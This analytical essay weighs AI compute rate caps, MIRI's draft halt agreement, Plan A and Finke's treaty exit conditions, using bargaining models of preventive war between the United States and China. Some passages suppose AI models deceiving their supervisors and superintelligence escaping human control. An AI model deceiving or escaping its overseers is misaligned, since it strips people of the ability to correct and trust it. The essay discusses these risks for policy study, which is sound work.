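In Chadefaux's basic model, two states bargain over two periods. Each offer divides territory, which both states want for its own sake, and resources, which matter only because they determine the chance of winning a war. Chadefaux proves that every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither state relies on a threat or promise that it would have no reason to carry out. By giving up resources now, the rising state reduces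 what it could gain by fighting later, so its rival no longer has to trust it to show restraint.

An agreed rate cap is a bargain of this kind. In the earlier example, the rising state expected its chance of winning to reach 0.7, which would have entitled it to at least 0.63 of the benefit each year. It would not have received that much, because its rival would have attacked first and left it with an expected 0.27. If it accepts a limit that holds its chance of winning at 0.34, it can get as much as 0.37 in peace. A leading country can therefore have a selfish reason to slow down, but only if its rival is able and willing to attack. Otherwise, it would be giving up an advantage for nothing. Much of the disagreement about preventive war over AI is therefore also about whether this bargain is worth making.

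The European Coal and Steel Community, one of Chadefaux's historical cases, is a useful comparison because it dealt with the inputs to military power. France, West Germany and four other countries founded it in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could monitor production and fine members, but it could not physically enforce its decisions. Chadefaux argues that monitoring would still have given early warning, and that a sustained violation would have revealed hostile intentions. The arrangement also let the German economy grow, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had held it back. An agreement on AI chips could work similarly, but France and West Germany both had American protection and expected to profit from a shared market, while the United States and China have no stronger power to protect them from each other.

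### Where the bargain can fail

Chadefaux's result depends on the two states being able to trade power freely, and he describes several situations in which they cannot. All of them could arise with AI. So could hidden build-ups, which his model excludes by assuming that both sides are fully informed.

A state that gives up power to reassure one rival also weakens itself against others. In Chadefaux's three-state version, this loss can be large enough to make war the better choice, and each additional rival increases it. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI, so a common cap might do little to weaken them against those countries at first. Over a decade, countries outside the agreement could gain ground. The two leaders could try to prevent this by restricting the supply of chips, but, as Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the most advanced chips come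 from Taiwan, whose status is itself in dispute.

Leaders who offer concessions can face a backlash at home. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a naval agreement that many in the army and on the right regarded as treason, and later that year a gunman shot him. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's schedule, and a rival that expects this will trust the schedule less from the start. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable commentary on the plan, predicts a partisan fight in the United States over the limit on robots, with Democrats wanting a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to create wealth. The permitted growth rate could then change after every election, making it hard for the Chinese government to plan several years ahead.

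Some sources of power cannot be divided into small units. A country's first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its position far more than its hundredth. The rising state must then choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one large enough to endanger itself. An AI system that could reliably locate submarines or disable an opponent's command network might have the same effect. Governments could ban that capability while letting general progress continue, as long as they recognised it in time. A limit on yearly growth in compute would not by itself prevent the capability from being developed.

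Knowledge raises a related difficulty, because a country cannot hand over a research method as it would a ship. Chadefaux answers that knowledge, training and morale mostly multiply the value of material resources. If power is roughly the product of the two, negotiators can still set it at any level by adjusting the material part. This fits AI unusually well, since effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods used. A country whose methods became three times as efficient could in principle offset the gain by cutting its training compute to a third. But both sides would first have to agree on how much the methods had improved, and researchers disagree widely about that.

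Finally, the rivals may not be equally patient. Chips earn money and train models, so a country that gives them up loses both income and power. Chadefaux shows that when the same resource supplies both, bargaining can fail if one side values the future more than the other. A declining state that cares about the future wants large concessions now to keep itself safe later, but a rising state that cares mostly about the present will not make them. He suggests that the most dangerous pairing would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, since autocrats can usually be more patient. That would describe a China falling further behind an accelerating United States. He warns, though, that nobody can observe patience directly, so this claim about types of government is a conjecture.

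### What governments could do with the time

In the model, both states are fully informed and can only wait between negotiations. Real governments could use that time, and part of the case for a slower pace rests on what they might do.

Small steps would give rivals time to learn what the technology does. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries take time to gain confidence in their systems without fearing that the other was racing ahead. That time would also help them judge the military balance. If a new model looked likely to break naval codes or find missile launchers, a government could test that before the next generation arrived, and might find the threat smaller or larger than it had feared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that more shared knowledge about frontier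 AI would probably reduce the chance of war, but concedes that a government could learn something that made it more inclined to fight.

Defences would address the power shift more directly. A country that secured its networks, dispersed its command posts or protected its nuclear forces would reduce the advantage a rival gained from each improvement in AI. In the model, Δ would be smaller for the same growth in compute. Such work takes years of procurement and construction, and AI can speed up only some of it. Defences help most if they improve faster than the means of attacking them, which a cap on growth does not ensure.

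Extra time could also let others catch up, especially if companies had to publish their methods, as in Plan A. *Plan A by AI 2040* welcomes this rule partly because it would weaken the incentive to race for better methods. A follower that is closing the gap has less reason to attack than one that expects to fall further behind. But publication works only if the parties can suppress covert projects, and the commentary now expresses more concern about these. The rule would also require the leading country to give up part of its lead, which may stop it from signing.

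AI might eventually ease the commitment problem. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects AI systems to be weak at enforcing agreements when a deal would have to start, but to improve a great deal later. It gives reliable lie detection, which would let leaders prove that they were not cheating, about a 70 percent chance of arriving in time. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, goes further and suggests that rivals could use AI to negotiate and enforce an agreement to give up hard power in return for other benefits. If so, a series of modest, renewable deals would only have to last until governments could make stronger ones.

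A partial slowdown could still be worse than none in one respect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how China might respond to an American drive towards superintelligence. Very fast progress could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. At speeds in between, where the transition takes months or years, China would probably have time to see the advantage coming and act against it. A limit that slowed AI from very fast to this middle speed, but still let the balance of power shift each year by more than a deal could cover, would give the weaker side more time to attack without reducing its reason to do so.

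## The case that a slower pace only postpones the decisive shift

A declining state that accepts a small loss this year can expect further losses in later years. Powell's condition, which gave a limit of 0.13 a year, omits those later losses because it compares an attack now with the terms available one year later. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, lets the two states look any number of years ahead and finds that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, though the war may come only after a delay. Critics of a rate cap can use this result to argue that if a state fights over where the balance of power will end up, slowing the change may not reduce its reason to fight.

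Krainin links his result to power transition theory, which traces major wars to a challenger's long rise against a dominant state. Powell doubted that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause war through the commitment problem, but his doubt is less reassuring if a slow shift can have the same effect over many years.

### Adding up a whole decade

Keep p, d and δ as before, and let p_n be the rising state's chance of winning in year n. The declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) from attacking now. In year n the rising state could fight and expect p_n(1 − d)/(1 − δ), so any peace that lasts until then must leave it at least that much from year n onwards. Seen from today, this minimum is worth δ^n times as much. If the two amounts add up to more than the total benefit, 1/(1 − δ), no schedule of concessions can satisfy both states. Multiplying everything by 1 − δ gives Krainin's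 condition. War follows if, for any future year n,

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ^n × p_n × (1 − d) > 1.

With n = 1, this is Powell's condition.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.7 in ten equal yearly steps, with the same values as before (p = 0.3, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.95). Each step is 0.04, less than a third of Powell's limit, so no single year breaks his condition. But the sum for year ten is 0.63 + 0.599 × 0.63 = 1.007, which exceeds 1, so war follows.

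Suppose the rising state tries to buy peace by giving up the whole benefit for ten years, which is worth 8.03 to the declining state today. From year ten, the rising state can insist on 12.6 of the remaining 20. That leaves 7.4 for the declining state, or 4.43 in today's terms. The most generous peace is therefore worth 12.46 to the declining state, slightly less than the 12.6 it can expect from attacking at once.

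If the same shift takes twenty years, the sum never rises above about 0.91, so the condition does not hold. A shift lasting eleven years would be enough to bring the maximum down to 0.99.

In the ten-year case, the danger is greatest at the start. After one peaceful year, the rising state's chance of winning is 0.34 and the sum has fallen to 0.99. By then the declining state has less left to lose and is less likely to win a war to prevent the loss.

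### How far ahead governments look

The result depends heavily on δ. A loss ten years away counts for 60 percent of the same loss today if δ is 0.95, and 90 percent if it is 0.99. The table gives the largest value of Krainin's sum when the rising state's chance of winning climbs evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. If that value is above 1, no deal can hold.

| Length of the transition | Shift per year | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.97 | δ = 0.99 |
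|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 5 years | 0.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 15 years | 0.027 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 20 years | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| 50 years | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Capping growth in training compute at 58 percent a year would spread a thousandfold increase over fifteen years instead of five. If that increase produced the whole shift from 0.3 to 0.7, then with δ at 0.95 the cap would lower the sum from 1.12 to 0.94 and make a deal possible. With δ at 0.97, the sum would still be 1.03, too high for a deal. Very patient governments, with δ at 0.99, could reach a deal only if the transition took at least 53 years.

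As δ approaches 1, the speed of the shift stops mattering and only its total size determines whether there is war. For a deal to hold, the total shift must stay below d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefit that war destroys. This limit is 0.11 when war destroys 10 percent of the benefit, 0.25 when it destroys 20 percent and 0.43 when it destroys 30 percent.

It is hard to know which column of the table describes real governments. A president who will leave office within a few years may care little about the balance of power in 2045, but a ruling party that expects to govern for decades may care a great deal, as may any government that thinks the state's survival is at stake. Leaders could think further ahead about AI than they do about most issues, which would weaken the case for a rate cap.

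In this model, a slower pace helps only because states give less weight to distant losses; extra rounds of talks do not help by themselves. Krainin's condition compares what each state could secure by force with the total available, so it applies no matter who makes the offers or how often the two sides meet. Meeting more often cannot make a shift of 0.2 in one year safe, although comparing each meeting only with the next suggests that it could. Each half-year step of 0.1 passes the test on its own, but the sum for the whole year is 1.06, and a meeting halfway through does not change it. If extra time does more than postpone losses, it must be because governments use it to learn, build defences or change the terms of the competition.

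A successful delay also does not protect the declining state's position. At the start of the twenty-year transition, that state could have secured 0.63 of the benefit each year by force. At the end it can secure 0.27 by force, and its rival will accept no less than 0.63. The two governments can still renegotiate, but the declining state can get at most 0.37.

### A jump at the end of a smooth curve

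A rate cap could keep compute growing smoothly and power could still shift in one large step, most likely because AI research had been automated. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that even with a tenfold cut in research compute, only six months would pass between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence. A training run only 58 percent larger than the last could therefore comply with the cap and still produce the system that begins this transition.

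Suppose the threshold raises the rising state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6 in a single year. Just before the jump, the left side of Powell's condition is 1.14, so no deal can hold. If both governments expect the jump in fifteen years, Krainin's sum is 0.88 today, but it grows each year and passes 1 when seven years remain. A deal could work for eight years and then fail without any change in either country's AI capabilities. The danger builds until the jump arrives, whereas in an even decline it fades as the shift proceeds.

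In practice, nobody knows when the jump would happen. If it were equally likely in every year, the same reasoning would rule out a lasting deal once the yearly chance exceeded about 11 percent. A rate cap might make a deal possible again if it delayed the threshold enough to cut that chance from 20 percent to 7 percent, even though the jump would be just as large. But the two governments would have to roughly agree on the chance, and forecasters disagree widely about when AI will automate its own research.

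In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself, as well as to deny them to a rival. The bargaining model leaves out this motive, because in that model only the declining state has a reason to attack first. Both states might have a reason to do so near a threshold that seemed to offer lasting dominance.

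Smooth progress in AI could also produce sudden changes in other technologies. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. Navies expect a new missile submarine to serve for about forty years, so they could lose the ability to hide their nuclear forces long before they had replacements. A government that watched only the growth of training compute would have little warning of this.

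Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, as 80,000 Hours reports, and its ceiling would stop rising before superintelligence. These rules would keep the parties from crossing the threshold by accident. But the parties would still intend to lift the ceiling one day, and a state that expected to lose when they did would face the same problem as in the fifteen-year example. Plan A therefore also needs the two countries to cross the threshold together.

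### Agreements that end before the transition does

An agreement can spread the transition over twenty years only if it lasts that long. Supporters of Plan A also worry that it might not, which is why they do not simply want AI to advance as slowly as possible. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. New START, the last of the nuclear treaties he cites as precedents, was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026.

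Friedman, a critic of the plan, points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own supporters see about a 48 percent chance of the deal breaking down or losing much of its force within a decade. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the deal would have only a 27 percent chance of lasting twenty years intact.

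The risk may fall over time, though. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment at 35 to 40 percent within the first five years. If both estimates are right, a deal that survived those years would have only a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. Better lie detection and other verification tools might lower the risk further, but new AI systems could raise it. An agreement that became more stable with age would be a better basis for a slow transition. Both estimates are guesses by people who favour the deal, and the five-year figure came with wide error bars.

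In the bargaining model, a collapse of the agreement can lead to war. Suppose the agreement spreads a rise in one state's chance of winning, from 0.3 to 0.7, over twenty years, but ends after ten, when the chance is 0.5. If the remaining shift of 0.2 then takes place within a year, the left side of Powell's condition is 1.05 and war follows. Chips that the limit had held back could help make the shift that fast.

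Matters are worse if both governments know the date in advance. Krainin's sum then passes 1 in the fifth year, so the agreement could fail with half its term left. Fixed expiry dates, such as those in the 2015 Iran deal, may therefore weaken an agreement well before it expires.

Alexander also cites the AI Futures Project, which expects inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Cheaper hardware would also limit how long a slowdown could last, because a model that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could not find every such machine. He adds that a long delay prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and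 engineered pandemics, though he thinks this concern would still allow a delay of decades.

Plan A's supporters conclude that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces their argument that if the race to superintelligence must resume, it should resume sooner, under good conditions, rather than later, in the middle of a chaotic contest. This makes sense if the main danger is losing control of AI, because each year of supervised progress gives researchers better systems to study and work with. The argument is less convincing if the aim is to keep the peace between rivals. With δ at 0.95, a ten-year transition was slightly too fast for the declining state to accept, and a twenty-year transition may outlast the agreement, so there might be no pace that is both slow enough for that state and fast enough to finish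 while the agreement holds.

Better inspection would not remove this conflict. As Friedman argues, monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an obligation, but it cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes. In Krainin's model, war can occur even when both sides know everything about each other's strength.

### Whether the total shift is fixed

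Each of these calculations treats the final balance of power as fixed, but an agreement may be able to change it. If both countries' compute grows at the same capped rate, neither gains on the other in compute, however long the cap lasts. Plan A goes further in the *AI 2040* scenario, where its rule on publishing research lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Chadefaux's result that rivals can keep the peace by bargaining over power itself supports this approach.

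Reducing the total shift can help even when slowing it cannot. With δ at 0.99, a twenty-year rise in one state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 gave a sum of 1.15. If the agreement stopped the rising state at parity, a 0.5 chance of winning, the sum would be just under 1. The objection that a slower pace only postpones the shift is therefore strongest against a limit that slows both countries but lets the gap between them keep widening. Such a gap could open even under equal limits on training compute, for example if one country had much better methods or far more chips for running its models.

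The shift may also be smaller than its supporters and critics assume. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether an American lead of about eight months would bring dominance in every field, and whether Chinese leaders would foresee it if it did. China is ahead in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, so it might not fall behind at all. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would weaken China's reason to want a deal but might strengthen America's, since the side falling behind generally has more to gain from one. The two countries could even change places over fifteen or twenty years. A government that thinks its decline may reverse has less reason to attack early, and a slow transition leaves more time for a reversal.

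History partly supports this reply. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (2011) finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. Declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, but no democracy has started one. Declining democracies have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. But in a race for advanced AI, the declining state might be China, which is authoritarian. Democracies have also used preventive force short of war, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An attack on a rival's data centres might fall into the same category.

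Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the danger depends on the declining state's military strategy. War is likely if that state plans to win quickly by outmanoeuvring the enemy. If it plans to wear the enemy down, he expects the shift to pass peacefully. This fits the bargaining model, in which a state that expects to win quickly and with little loss faces a low d. A government that believed it could disable a rival's AI programme with a cyberattack might make the same judgement. However, twelve cases is a small sample, and none of these shifts took place between nuclear powers.

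A slow transition also looks less safe because Krainin's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. When the sum is below 1, some division of the benefit over time would satisfy both states, but they may not reach it. Suppose the rising state can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer each year. The declining state knows today that, from next year onwards, it will be offered no more than it could get by fighting. The largest yearly shift that a deal can cover then falls from 0.13 to about 0.02. The twenty-year transition just passes this stricter test, but the fifteen-year transition fails it, even though its sum in the table is only 0.94 with δ at 0.95.

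The way the two sides bargain therefore matters when the sum is below 1, because a bad procedure can ruin a deal that was otherwise possible. No procedure can save a deal when the sum is above 1. This strengthens the complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no rules for settling disputes between the two governments. Rules that guaranteed the declining state a share of what both sides save by avoiding war would give it more reason to wait, but only if it expected the rising state to keep following them once it was strong enough to refuse.

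## The case for a fixed ceiling or a halt

The arguments so far start from the premise that AI will keep advancing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, thinks it should stop. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, because nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals people intend. If they are right, keeping two rivals even matters little, because a schedule of permitted growth would still lead them to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, compares several possible futures, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one in which countries build the means to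 halt dangerous development and then use them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft text of an agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. The MIRI team released the draft in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026.

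The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body could pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. It would use about a five-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. This level cap is so far below the frontier that it amounts to a halt.

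A ceiling on compute doesn't stop methods from improving, so the agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If that rate held, inspectors would have to lower this allowance to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. After five years they would have to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and the next such invention might come with little warning.

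The restrictions would cover research on methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as on more efficient AI chips and ways to spread a training run across many sites. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit on compute effective.

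### Why MIRI rejects a schedule

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI system that can do AI research on its own. Developers can estimate the FLOP used in a training run in advance, but they find out what the model can do only after training it, which may be too late. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Its researchers call their limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble and do not claim to know that it is safe. They set it below the 2025 frontier because they judged that the models of that time were not yet dangerous in the way that concerns them.

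A rate cap slows progress toward dangerous AI but doesn't stop it. Suppose the dangerous level takes 100 times the effective compute of today's best models. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what developers get from it, they reach that level in about 1.7 years. If a cap held the growth of training compute to 58 percent a year while methods kept improving threefold, they would reach it in just under three years. Even if the cap held total effective compute to 58 percent growth, they would reach it in ten years, whether or not anyone had learned to control the resulting AI.

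MIRI also wants governments to act before a dangerous system exists. Limits on training are enough only as long as no existing model could cause a catastrophe. Once one could, governments would also have to control how people use models, which would take much more intrusive inspection. Systems that could do AI research would make matters worse, because they could find methods to make up for the restricted chips. Slow negotiations could therefore undermine the draft, because it exempts models that already exist, and after several years those could include the kind of system the draft was meant to prevent.

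A fixed limit may also be easier to enforce. Developers could use only approved methods in the runs that inspectors watch, so any unfamiliar technique would be evidence of illegal research. Under a rate cap, new methods would be legal and appear all the time, and inspectors would have to work out how much each one added to AI capabilities. Some supporters of a halt add that officials can understand and defend a rule against training new frontier models, while a rising limit requires a new judgement each time it rises.

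However, part of this advantage is lost when the ceiling is low. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24, and that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips. Governments would also have to keep track of the people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

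### Plan S

*AI 2040* includes a near-total pause as an alternative to Plan A, its main recommendation. The AI Futures Project calls this alternative Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the group's preferred version, governments would stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years working out a safe way forward and then resume. One of Plan A's authors has in mind a halt of at least three to five years, followed by much slower progress than in Plan A, which opens with a pause of about one year. When a reader objected that Plan A was too permissive, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

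*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's criteria for choosing between the plans. Plan S is better if the deal between the two countries would be stable, and if building more capable systems early on would do little for safety or add more danger than it removed. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and those systems would be useful and safe to study. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If either deal broke down after three years, researchers would have had help from improving AI systems under Plan A, but only from the old models under Plan S.

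MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that AI help with alignment would be worth much. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he expects people working on alignment with AI systems to converge on wrong answers and to press on when they should back off. He still gives Plan A some chance, because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so Plan A fails their standard even by its own author's estimate.

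One reader suggested a stronger form of Plan S, in which both sides would also destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them would take perhaps 10 to 20 years, so if the deal failed, the two sides would have time to revive it. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where data centres would be enormous, but it might be enough to overtake everyone if the chip industry had been dismantled and talks about resuming AI development had stalled. In its draft, MIRI allows existing chips to remain so that people can keep using current models, and accepts that a country could break out faster as a result.

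### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. A rate cap would have most of these drawbacks to a lesser degree. Companies could still sell something better every year, and each government could tell its voters that progress was continuing, so support for a cap might last longer. But a halt may sacrifice less than it seems to. Rodriguez and Cox write that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years.

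A halt would also need enforcement against countries that never agreed to it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement (2026) describes measures ranging from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Force would be a last resort outside emergencies, and the two leading powers would review each use of it. MIRI hopes that inspections and a dispute procedure would make such attacks unnecessary. But the agreement would authorise attacks very like the preventive ones that a rate cap is supposed to make less tempting.

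Neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign when Scher and colleagues wrote, so their proposal builds up to the agreement in stages. In MIRI's path, the two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI chips and research at home. They would then set up secure communication channels and give each other advance notice of large training runs before negotiating binding limits. The public has shown some interest in a ban. Scher and colleagues cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

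A ban in one country would achieve little unless other countries joined it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How a halt would end

MIRI wants a ban that could last for decades but would not be permanent. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to do the work. They leave the exact terms open. They also accept that leaders might have to choose between letting a covert project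 succeed and ending the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, tries to fill in the missing terms. He surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them contains a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Most of their exit provisions cover countries that want to leave before then.

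Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to a ceiling on training compute and raise it in stages. He judges conditions for raising it by four criteria, given here in descending order of weight. First, a condition should accurately track whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies work to meet its letter and opponents of AI work to block it. Second, it should preserve each country's sovereignty by leaving a plausible way out if its government changes its mind. Third, everyone should be able to verify whether the parties have met it. Fourth, it should have worked in earlier treaties.

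These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, and many treaties have time limits, but the date doesn't show whether the risk has fallen, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety would be more accurate but harder to define. Finke gives the example of a defence against misuse that no tester broke on all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours of attacks. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the absence of AI accidents would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

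Finke therefore recommends fixing the limit for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for going beyond it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to a later protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limit at the start and postpone only the terms for relaxing it.

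A country could leave Finke's agreement with four months' notice, because members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. Four months is about the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre so far. MIRI would require twelve months' notice, during which the other parties could make sure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

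A rate cap needs no such condition, because its schedule already includes each increase. The designs differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree.

| Design | Result if the governments cannot agree on the next step |
|---|---|
| Rate cap | The limit rises on schedule |
| Plan A | The ceiling stays where it is |
| MIRI draft | The ceiling stays where it is |
| Finke's proposal | The limit ends after five years |

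By Finke's criteria, a rate cap resembles a time limit because it is easy to verify but isn't tied to risk. It does avoid a single decisive date, so companies have less to gain from stockpiling or lobbying before that date. But if signs of danger appeared in the sixth year, a government that wanted to continue could insist that the others keep to the schedule. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto any increase if it benefited from the standstill, even after researchers had solved the safety problems.

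In the bargaining model, a halt with a known end date has the same weakness as any agreement with a fixed expiry. Suppose, with the earlier values of d and δ, that a halt holds the rising state's chance of winning at 0.3 for five years and both governments expect it to jump to 0.7 in the sixth. Krainin's sum is then 1.09 on the day they sign, so no deal can hold. A deal could hold only if the jump were at least eleven years away. Finke suggests that governments publish plans for how they will act internationally once advanced AI arrives, but a published plan does not bind a state that has since become much stronger. The terms for ending a halt would have to settle the balance of power as well as safety.

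### Speed or level

Suppose the United States and China advance at the same capped rate, renegotiate their agreement every year without a crisis, and reach superintelligence together in 2045. Neither has gained on the other, so the cap has worked for someone who mainly fears a war over a sudden power shift. But MIRI expects both countries to lose control of the superintelligence they have built, and would count the outcome as a failure however peaceful the years before it.

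If superintelligence turned out to be easy to control, MIRI's main reason for a halt would disappear. There would still be a case for limiting the pace, because a country that got superintelligence a year before its rival could gain a decisive advantage. A halt would prevent that power shift too, which is why Scher and colleagues hope for support from people who do not share their fear of losing control. But it would also deny both countries decades of benefits they could have had while growing at the same rate.

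Plan A agrees with MIRI that the level matters, and would stop raising its ceiling before superintelligence. It differs from MIRI on how high the ceiling can safely go and how long a deal would last. A pure rate cap such as Nardo's has no stopping point before its final year, and adding one would answer part of MIRI's objection. But governments would then have to choose the level at which growth must stop without knowing where the danger begins.

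## The case for keeping a lead, and who gains under a common limit

A halt, a fixed ceiling and a rate cap would each require the United States to accept a limit while it is ahead, and many American officials think it should refuse. In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, said the United States led China by only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He raised the issue again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his reaction with Anthropic's proposal, made five weeks earlier, to let the government block the release of models that failed independent safety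 tests. Sacks objected that other countries would not follow such rules. The US government can impose rules on American companies, but it has no direct control over a Chinese company that lets anyone download its model.

### What a lead is worth

A lead can serve as a safety margin. If researchers need six months to stop their newest models from deceiving their supervisors, a country eight months ahead can take that time and still be first, but one level with its rival must either press on with a faulty system or fall behind. A leader that slows down now may therefore use up its margin while models are still fairly safe, and have none left for the most dangerous stage.

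A state with a lead can also get better terms. In the bargaining model, where war destroys 10 percent of the benefit, a state with a 0.7 chance of winning can insist on 63 percent of the benefit, while a state with a 0.5 chance can insist on 45 percent. If the United States let China catch up before the two reached a lasting agreement, it would have less to offer China and less to threaten it with.

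Some critics see no reason to accept such a limit. In comments reproduced in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the models of 2026 safe. He points out that safety has improved alongside capability, and expects this to continue because customers want products that follow instructions. The writer Ramez Naam considers Plan A's controls on computing authoritarian, whatever their intent, and does not accept that runaway AI is a greater danger than the Chinese government's oppression of its people. Both disagree with Plan A's supporters mainly about how capable and dangerous AI will become, so better terms between the rivals would not change their minds.

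However, a lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and a government that believes every month counts will be reluctant to give up six. A lead over China also doesn't allow one American company to pause if another is a few weeks behind it. And a growing lead gives China more reason to act before it is too late.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

The July letter from AI company employees asked for government help because no company could slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American companies and policymakers also worried that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

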